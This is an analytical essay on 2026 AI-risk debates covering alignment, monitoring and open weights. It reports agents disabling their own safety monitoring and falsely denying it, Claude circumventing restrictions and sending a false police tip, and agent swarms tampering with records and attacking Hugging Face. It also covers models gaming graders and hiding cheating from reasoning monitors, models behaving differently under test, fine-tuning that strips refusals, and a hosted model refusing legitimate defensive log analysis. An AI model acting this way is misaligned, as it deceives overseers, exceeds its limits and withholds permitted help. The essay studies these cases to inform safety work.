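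Two later cases are harder to explain. On 20 October OpenAI said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. It would help most to know whether the monitoring was in the way. An agent that switches off a monitor because it is slowing down a job is careless or reckless, but one that switches off a monitor that isn't affecting its work is behaving as if it prefers not to be watched. The false denial needs a similar check. The agent may have learned to give its users good news, in which case it should also hide ordinary mistakes unrelated to monitoring.

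Anthropic published its own cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

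In one of those cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and objected that Anthropic took two months to notice and report it. It is hard to think of an aim the tip could have served, and it seems much more likely that the model blundered while doing a task. For the cases where Claude got around a restriction, Anthropic could repeat the tasks with an easy way for it to say "I can't do this without permission", and make clear that saying so counts as a good result. The behavior should mostly disappear if Claude was just too persistent in trying to finish the task, but would continue if it was seeking access for some other reason.

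Google reported a more encouraging result in October. Its Gemini 4 Argon model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, according to the company's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Gaming a grade fits over-persistence, because training rewards the grade. Sabotaging a monitor would have been better evidence that the model had an aim of its own.

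The strength of that evidence depends on how many times Google looked and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that does a million jobs a day would commit about 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. A model that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test. The best check would be to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work that it has no reason to think anyone is examining.

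### If it is only persistence

In most cases, the public evidence from 2026 favours over-persistence as the explanation, though the attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception. This is still a concern, because Omohundro's argument needs only a system that pursues an ordinary goal too persistently, not one with strange desires of its own. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and this led them to gather information, recruit help and tamper with records. Sutskever warns of the same kind of failure on a larger scale, in which a powerful system pursues a sensible goal too single-mindedly.

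The two readings have different practical consequences. If agents are merely too persistent, developers can expect smaller tasks, tighter limits and credit for stopping to help. Ng's picture of controllable software would then be roughly right about the remedy. In September, Nvidia announced a product to keep agents within their instructions and said it could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If agents have aims that outlast the task, limits would still hold them for a time, but stating the task more carefully would not help, because they were never pursuing the task.

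Amodei has called the July swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", which fits either reading, and his case for slowing down doesn't depend on which is right. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million depends partly on the answer. He can accept that every incident of 2026 was a bug and keep his estimate, as long as such bugs stay small enough to notice and repair. An agent that attacked Hugging Face after already passing its test would be much harder for him to explain.

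## Whether alignment can be solved along the way

When an AI system misbehaves, its developers look for the cause, change the training or the limits on the system, and release a better version. Ng's confidence depends on this continuing to work as systems become more capable. Amodei thinks it can work, but not if companies keep building new models as fast as they have been.

### Learning from crashes

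Aviation became safe this way, but people died in the process. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and in January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its other Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They couldn't find it, so they made about 60 changes to address every cause they could think of, and the planes went back into service in March. Two weeks later another one broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. The metal split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation was wearing out the cabin, and manufacturers built later airliners to withstand it.

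The two crashes were impossible to miss. They killed 56 people but left everyone else alive to learn from them. The 60 changes failed because the engineers made them without knowing what was wrong. The Comet then stayed on the ground until they understood the fault, and no faster jet with the same weakness carried passengers in the meantime. People can therefore learn from failure only if they can see it, survive it, and repair the fault before the next, stronger system arrives.

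AI has some advantages over aircraft here. A developer can repeat a test a million times, and can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours unless it has published the weights. But every copy of a model has the same faults, so they can all fail at once. A model's misbehaviour may also change when it is being watched, whereas a fuselage cracks the same way with or without an inspector present.

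### Ng: ordinary engineering is enough

Ng compared controlling AI to controlling aeroplanes in his statement to the Senate forum of December 2023. He said that nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly, because of turbulence and pilots' mistakes, and that early aeroplanes killed many people. But engineers learned from the crashes, and passengers now board without fearing for their lives. He thinks developers are learning to control AI in the same way. He added that people already control things much more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and nation states.

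Recent OpenAI models give him some support. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests in June, but *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly better aligned". Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, has an interest in praising its models, but his essay calls for slower progress.

Ng's argument depends on AI improving gradually, so that each failure is only a little worse than one people have already survived. He expects this because he thinks building AI takes a lot of manual work. His comparison with corporations is weaker. Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists and testify in court, and no corporation can make a million copies of its best employee overnight.

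### Amodei: it can be done, with more time

Amodei places his hopes in better training, in methods for inspecting the inside of a model, and in having enough time to use both.

Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well. In one, another AI system grades the model's actions against a written standard, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and training rewards the actions that meet the standard. This can be very effective on average, but how well it works depends on which situations came up in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had been taught.

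The other way is to train the model on plenty of text that encourages good behaviour, so that it starts out with decent habits of thought. But if the developer then trains it hard on very difficult goals, the model can learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves them.

Training can therefore look successful when it isn't, which is why Amodei emphasizes looking inside models. Researchers look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to particular ideas, then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. He has compared this to an MRI scan, and in April 2025 he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models this way by 2027. Anthropic had recently tested the approach by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only talk to the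 model, without seeing inside it or looking at its training data. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a problem to find, and investigators of a real model wouldn't know whether there was one.

#### Why 2023 was too early

Amodei dismissed the pause proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak for their failures to be instructive. Even in January 2026, he wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than anyone had. By September, after the July attack, he was calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

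This reasoning implies that developers have only a short period in which to study such failures safely, because a model has to be capable enough to deceive people in interesting ways but still weak enough for them to catch and stop it. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, that period might last only two or three years in all, and a delay that extended it by a year or two would add a great deal. The same delay would be worth much less after models had become too capable to catch.

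### Sutskever: bad values as bad learning

Sutskever connects alignment to his complaint that models learn badly. In the November 2025 interview, he told Patel that an AI's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are both fragile, and he asked whether both weaknesses might be cases of unreliable generalization. For example, a model might learn from thousands of examples that it shouldn't mislead customers, but still mislead another AI system because none of the examples included one, whereas an honest person wouldn't need a separate example for that case.

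If he is right, a system that generalized as well as people do would be more capable and easier to align. This helps explain why a company named Safe Superintelligence spends its time studying how machines learn. Pachocki also calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He distinguishes following a goal someone sets from keeping good values in unfamiliar situations, and considers the second more important in the long run.

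But an AI could learn what people value without sharing their values. A good con artist understands honesty, trust and shame very well, and can use that understanding on strangers. Better generalization would help an AI work out what people want in an unfamiliar situation, but it is less clear that it would make the AI want the same thing.

#### Caring for sentient life

Sutskever also wants companies to aim for an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life, meaning any being that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making an AI care about people alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. People appear to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suspects that human empathy, including empathy for animals, grew out of this. An AI that used its model of itself to understand other minds might come to care about them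 too.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about all sentient life equally might give people very little weight. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He proposed it for a short list of ideas that companies could draw on.

The proposal also assumes that the AI will be sentient, which nobody knows how to check. Sutskever conceded that people's empathy for animals may not be strong enough, and most people who feel it still eat animals. An AI that cared deeply about animals might also conclude that it should act against the people who farm them, which is close to one of the failures Amodei fears.

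Sutskever's best argument that such values are possible is that evolution produced something similar. Nearly everyone cares about what others think of them, even people with serious mental illnesses. Evolution can easily make people like the smell of food, because the nose detects particular chemicals. But no organ detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many clues. Sutskever considered whether evolution had simply marked a place in the brain and made people care about whatever happens there. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the normal regions in the remaining half. So a learning system can reliably acquire a complicated value, but no one, including him, knows how to copy the method.

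He was tentative about the long run too. He thought things could go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems cared about people. After that, he suggested, people might have to become part AI through brain implants to stay involved, though he said twice that he didn't like this answer.

### Hassabis, Karpathy and Li

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he was confident that researchers could solve the technical problem of alignment if they had enough time and the best of them worked on it together. He thought a race between separate projects would make it much harder. He runs one of the leading teams in that race, which may be why he was readier than Amodei to say he would support a pause that everyone joined.

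Karpathy hasn't set out a theory of alignment, but in his October 2025 interview he gave a clear example of why it is difficult. Developers had trained a model on mathematics problems and used a second model to grade its work. The scores rose until they were nearly perfect. Someone then read the solutions and found that they began sensibly but turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grading model scored as excellent. The developers could teach the grader to reject that string, but Karpathy expected training to produce another, because large networks have endless blind spots of this kind. A person could see this fault at a glance, but a fault would be harder to spot if the answer also looked good to people.

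Li has said little about alignment as a technical problem. Her most relevant contribution is the California working group's call for an incident reporting system. Aviation has had one for decades, and it lets airlines learn from each other's near misses.

### OpenAI's four-year promise

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to do the remaining research.

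Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for ten months. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The four years end in July 2027, and nobody has announced a solution. The episode shows how easily a company can drop such a promise, but it doesn't show that four years was too short, since the team had less than one.

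The plan continued after the Superalignment team ended. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher and working on alignment with it as OpenAI's first priority. Anthropic's Claude agents outscored two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that came from the team's research.

#### Leike's reply to the pessimists

Leike moved to Anthropic and grew more hopeful. In early 2026 he wrote that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. He has argued since 2022 that people need only align a system good enough to help with alignment research and then check its work, which he thinks is easier than doing the work themselves. That system would help align its successor, and so on, so people wouldn't have to work out how to align a superintelligence on their own.

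Pachocki gives some support to the idea of learning as one goes. Two of the most useful safety methods came out of general progress in AI. Training on people's ratings of answers was essential to the first good assistants, and developers could monitor models' written reasoning only after models learned to reason in writing. Researchers who had stopped in 2019 to solve alignment in theory probably wouldn't have found either method.

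An OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in AI doubts that Leike's plan will work. The researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that models may already be close to giving systematically biased advice about alignment, for instance because of how they expect their supervisor to react. It adds that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real responsibility for work that models do.

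Leike's argument is strong for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that nobody could have written, but alignment research has no such checker. If an AI system proposes a training method that it says will keep the next model honest, people can test that model, but the plan then depends on how good the tests are. Companies have already started relying on this kind of help in a small way. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude.

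### Can developers see the failures?

The best way to understand a modern model's behaviour has been to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. METR learned much of what it knows about the July attack by reading the agents' reasoning. Pachocki explains that developers have been able to trust this reasoning because a model has no direct incentive to keep anything out of it if training grades only the result. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model in 2024 mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look nice.

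He now says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models increasingly reason while interacting with people, other AI systems and software tools, and the company has to supervise many of those interactions. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to partly make up for this with monitors that read the activity inside the network, but he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted.

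#### Google's accidental experiment

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did grade the model's written reasoning, because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to it. Google didn't release any model from that run.

Suppose a task asks for a program that passes ten tests. In one attempt, the model writes in its reasoning that it will just store the ten expected answers, and does so. In another, it stores the answers without mentioning it. A grader that reads the reasoning catches the first attempt but may well miss the second. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it, even though the developer meant to discourage all cheating.

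Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If cheating rose as much as the signs of it, 1,000 cases at the start would have become 1,260 in the same amount of work at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model by how often its reasoning mentioned cheating would have thought the problem had more than halved.

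In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

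This mistake is easy to avoid once a company knows about it, but companies keep making it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure quite a lot. More generally, if developers train a model against any signal they use to detect bad behaviour, they may remove the signal and keep the behaviour.

Sometimes nobody has tested for a capability yet. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist.

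#### Models that recognise a test

*Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that tests are failing for a different reason. Models increasingly understand their circumstances, including when someone is testing them. They will therefore behave well in tests, explain persuasively how well aligned they are, and reveal almost nothing about what they would do if people could no longer restrain them. It says models may already be as capable as they can get before good test results stop meaning anything.

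A simple calculation shows how much would be lost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A safe model passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 50 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 11\%$$

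Ten such passes, if they are independent, bring the chance that the model is dangerous below one in 3,000. But if a dangerous model recognises the tests and passes each of them 98 per cent of the time, one pass lowers the chance only from 20 to 19.8 per cent, and ten lower it to about 18, so the company learns little from the results.

The statement's claim that future experiments will tell us almost nothing new is too strong. The agents in July knew they were taking a test, expected an automatic scorer to examine their work and misbehaved anyway, so recognising a test doesn't yet guarantee good behaviour. Developers can also interfere with that recognition. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it no longer treated a test as one, and it behaved worse. Inspecting the model's internals therefore revealed information that the ordinary test had missed.

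Someone who expects a dangerous model to look safe is also hard to argue with, because no amount of good behaviour could reassure them. The statement's author accepts this and concludes that slowing down alone won't reduce the long-term risk enough. Cotra's more modest criticism, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught its models to game the tests.

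### Can people survive the failures?

People have survived every failure so far, most of them with little damage. The most careful outside judgement of whether this would continue with Anthropic's models came in October 2026 from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic had previously called that risk "very low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

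Anthropic gives four arguments that its models don't have a severe hidden misalignment affecting everything they do. It thinks each argument alone makes such a misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". If its models are misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Four moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. At least two of these rely on how Anthropic's models have behaved under examination, one on experience with earlier models and one on an assessment of the current ones. Both could be wrong for the same reason if the models recognise tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may do so more often than it believes.

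Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

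The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. Reviewers with more access might have found stronger safeguards or more problems.

Its reasoning matters more than its verdict. A model that is safe because it isn't very capable becomes less safe with every improvement, and AI systems are improving quickly. The safety of such a model is little evidence that a more capable version would be safe.

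Models' growing ability to break into computer systems makes this more urgent. Pachocki expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure, which would let them do great harm without a physical body. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. But he also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

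### Can developers repair the faults in time?

Some fixes for misalignment clearly work, but others only seem to. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study, though nobody had trained it to do any of this.

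The researchers then applied standard safety training, using ordinary chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. A company that ran only the chat-like tests would have thought it had solved the problem, much as the Comet's engineers thought their 60 changes had covered the fault.

The same study found that more varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. The oddest remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but it no longer went on to sabotage and other misbehavior, apparently because it had stopped associating cheating with being the sort of system that does bad things. This is good evidence for Ng and Amodei, since researchers discovered an alarming fault, learned something about its cause and found an easy fix. It also fits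 Sutskever's view that alignment depends on how lessons generalize.

A model's misbehavior is harder to diagnose when a company's reputation is at stake. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that explanation, according to a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. If the cause was partly in the model, correcting the configuration would not have fully fixed the problem.

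#### The time available

Developers also need time to notice a fault. Anthropic took two months to notice and report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. It also overlooked a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Suppose a company needs two months to notice a fault, three to understand it and one to correct it. If it produces a new model every six months, the correction is ready just in time for the next one. If AI doubles the pace of development, the next model arrives after three months, when the company has been investigating for only one. AI may speed up the investigation as well, and Leike is counting on this. But an investigation that has to wait for reports from the outside world, or for people to agree on what happened, won't speed up as much as writing code.

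The pace is hard to establish. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of the work. By contrast, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In May METR (2026) had decided that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

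Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence also stops other companies from learning from Anthropic's experience. Even people who saw the removed evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

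Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents. However, no rule yet makes companies wait until they understand a fault, as the Comet's operators eventually had to. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

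So far people have survived the failures. It is less certain that developers can detect and fix them in time, and the evidence from 2026 gives more reason to worry about both than the evidence from a year earlier. The newer evidence counts against Ng's assumption that ordinary engineering will keep up without special effort. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible, and the study of cheating suggests that parts of it may be easier than pessimists expect.

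### Evidence that would decide it

A larger version of Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment would test Amodei's claim directly. An outside group would take ten copies of a company's strongest model and train hidden aims into some of them. Investigators with full access would have a month to identify the altered copies. The group would repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, and the trend would be the important result. If investigators kept finding nearly all the hidden aims, Amodei and Leike would have good grounds for confidence. If they found nine in ten one year and five in ten the next, inspection would be becoming less reliable when it mattered most. Planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

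A company could check whether tests still predict how models behave in real work by publishing a forecast before each release of how often the model will cheat, get round restrictions or hide mistakes there. Outsiders would then measure the actual rates, with users' permission. Accurate forecasts for several models in a row would be strong evidence against the claim that tests are useless because models recognise them. If models behaved much worse in real work than in the tests, the claim would look right.

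Repairs are the easiest to check. Each time a company says it has fixed a fault, outsiders could look for the same fault in its next two models, in settings the company didn't use to test the fix. If Ng is right, most faults should stay fixed and new ones should be no harder to find. He would have good reason to reconsider if faults kept returning in forms that took longer to find each time.

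## Whether openness or concentration is the greater danger

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies, so it can't recall them or repair them if the model proves faulty. People who fear misuse see this as the main objection to open weights, while those who fear concentration of power see it as part of the attraction, because no company or government can take the copies away.

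### The two fears

Companies that keep their weights private try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that catch what gets past the refusals, and closing the accounts of suspicious users. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifiers, needs no account, and can train the refusals away. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained away the refusals in one of Meta's open models for less than $200 on a single graphics chip. Afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests. For this reason *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Amodei for relying on methods such as Claude's constitution, which offer little or no protection in an open model.

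Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology before pre-training. The resulting model resisted 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, although it could still use such information when it was provided in the prompt. This approach suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can find bugs to fix them can also find bugs to exploit.

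The fear of concentration applies even if a model does exactly what its owners want. If three companies own the only AI good enough to run a country's hospitals and defences, they can raise prices, cut customers off or influence what users believe. A government that controls those companies can do the same.

Companies that support open weights warn about concentration in Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but Anthropic had not.

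### How a licence sets one fear against the other

Suppose a government forbids anyone to release a model above some level of ability without a licence, and grants the licence only if the model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A company with a closed model can pass by showing that its refusals and classifiers hold up. The maker of an equally capable open model can't rely on either because users can remove them, so an honest tester would remove them first, and the model would probably fail. The rule would therefore ban most open models above its threshold, even though it doesn't mention open weights.

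Under licensing, fewer criminals would have a strong model. But the strongest AI would stay with the companies that hold licences, and the officials who grant them would gain power over those companies. The cost of complying would also reduce competition. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with sales of $10 million couldn't pay.

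Exempting open models would bring back the first problem, since a developer that failed the test could publish its weights instead. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both let people post any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Lawmakers more often exempt small companies. SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares start-ups, but a model that helps someone make a virus is just as dangerous however little revenue its developer has.

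A careful law can at least limit how officials use their new power. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would help a company that an official disliked, but not a developer of open models whose model failed a fair test.

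### Ng: the ladder and the sunlight

Ng made the best-known version of the charge against licensing in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source software, so they were stoking fear to win licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" and make it hard for newcomers to enter.

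He wants regulation to depend on how many people an application reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and its owner can afford to comply with more rules. He would also make the largest platforms give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. Regulating by reach works well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as disinformation, but it would miss a criminal who downloads a model and uses it alone.

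Ng argues that open models make AI cheaper and more secure. Human expertise is expensive because training a doctor or tutor takes years, but AI could let anyone hire such help cheaply. Open models keep the price down because many companies can run the same one. He also points out that some of the most secure software is open source, since anyone can look for flaws and developers fix them quickly, and he expects the same of open AI models.

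But programmers can read code and see a mistake in it, while nobody can spot a harmful goal by reading a model's billions of numbers. An open model at least lets outsiders run experiments that the developer of a closed model might not allow. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, the institute Li co-founded, told the institute that "open weights are progress", but he thinks science needs models that are open source in a fuller sense, which usually means publishing the training data and code too.

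Openness also supports Ng's estimate of the chance of extinction, which he reached by multiplying three probabilities. One was a chance of less than 1 per cent that no other leading AI system would notice a rogue one and help stop it. With many capable models, more systems could do this, but more could also go rogue.

#### The open model that helped Hugging Face

Ng thinks openness "casts sunlight on technology" and so makes it safer. His best recent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercially hosted model, the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had failed to help with the defence, and an open one had succeeded.

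The episode is good evidence that crude refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for releasing model weights to everyone, because a closed developer could offer security teams a version that refuses less. However, Hugging Face also avoided sending stolen credentials and other sensitive records to an outside firm, as a hosted model would have required.

Nvidia and more than 100 partners cited the same episode when they formed the Open Secure AI Alliance that month. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to examine more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The partners plan to share tools for defending software and controlling agents, such as a way to check an agent's identity before it enters a company's systems. Microsoft contributed a system in which AI agents look for bugs, debate whether the bugs are real and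 prove that someone could exploit them. The founding members included Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Tools that check identities mostly help defenders, but a tool that finds and proves bugs helps whoever runs it first. Ng now accepts that this matters. In 2023 he told the Senate forum that defenders gain the advantage when AI makes flaws easier to find, because they can patch them. He still expects that in the long run, but in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding flaws, he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that attackers might exploit them before defenders had the means to respond. He called this "a legitimate risk" that justified reasonable measures, but warned that governments are also tempted to regulate too much in response to legitimate risks. He gave the example of American states that require hundreds of hours of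 training for people who braid hair for a living.

#### Does the charge hold up?

The politics of 2026 partly fit Ng's account. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, then predicted that the Trump administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wondered whether Ball was confessing to a plan for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. More than 200 start-ups and investors formed a trade group to oppose a ban on the Chinese models, according to Newcomer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety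 legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that American warnings about risk grew louder just as these cheaper rivals were eroding American companies' lead.

But large companies were divided. OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, signed the letter defending open weights. Anthropic, the company that Ng's charge fits best, has supported laws that mostly restrict companies its size.

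Amodei answered the charge in a post on X. He said it was a false choice to either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely, because the effect of regulation depends on the specific rules. He compared good institutions to courts, which may look stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He also said that pacing would slow only the very best models and let other developers, including open ones, catch up.

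That answers Ng for a company well behind the leaders. It is a weaker answer for one that has nearly caught up, which would face the strictest rules just as it became a serious competitor. Ng's charge would be strongest against a rule that a large company already satisfies and a newcomer can't. Publishing a safety plan isn't much of a barrier, but maintaining classifiers, a security team and outside evaluators is a higher one, and an open developer could do all that and still fail to comply.

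### Li and the California bill

Li objected to a particular bill, SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

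In a Fortune article in August 2024, Li argued that the bill would hurt the people who depend on open models. A developer can't foresee everything others will do with modified versions of its model, so the threat of liability would make companies less willing to publish their models. She thought the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, since somebody might switch off the model their work relied on. Universities, which can't afford to train large models themselves, would lose the most.

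She overstated the shutdown requirement. Wiener had amended the bill before she wrote the article, so that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Her point about liability was stronger. Under the final text, someone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model took over responsibility for it, but the original developer remained responsible for cheaper changes. Because removing a model's refusals can cost less than $200, the developer of an open model might have had to defend itself in court over almost any misuse.

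Amodei was undecided about the bill too. He wrote in June 2026 that rules made before the dangers are clear tend to create a lot of useless work and miss the real problems, as his own company's voluntary rules had sometimes done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Ng had made the same point to the Senate forum, extending his motor comparison to say that judging AI by its size was like judging motors by their horsepower.

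#### The report of 2025

Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group that followed the veto. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and to loss of control had grown since the veto. It still didn't recommend a licence or a shutdown switch, and emphasised disclosure, as it had in the draft.

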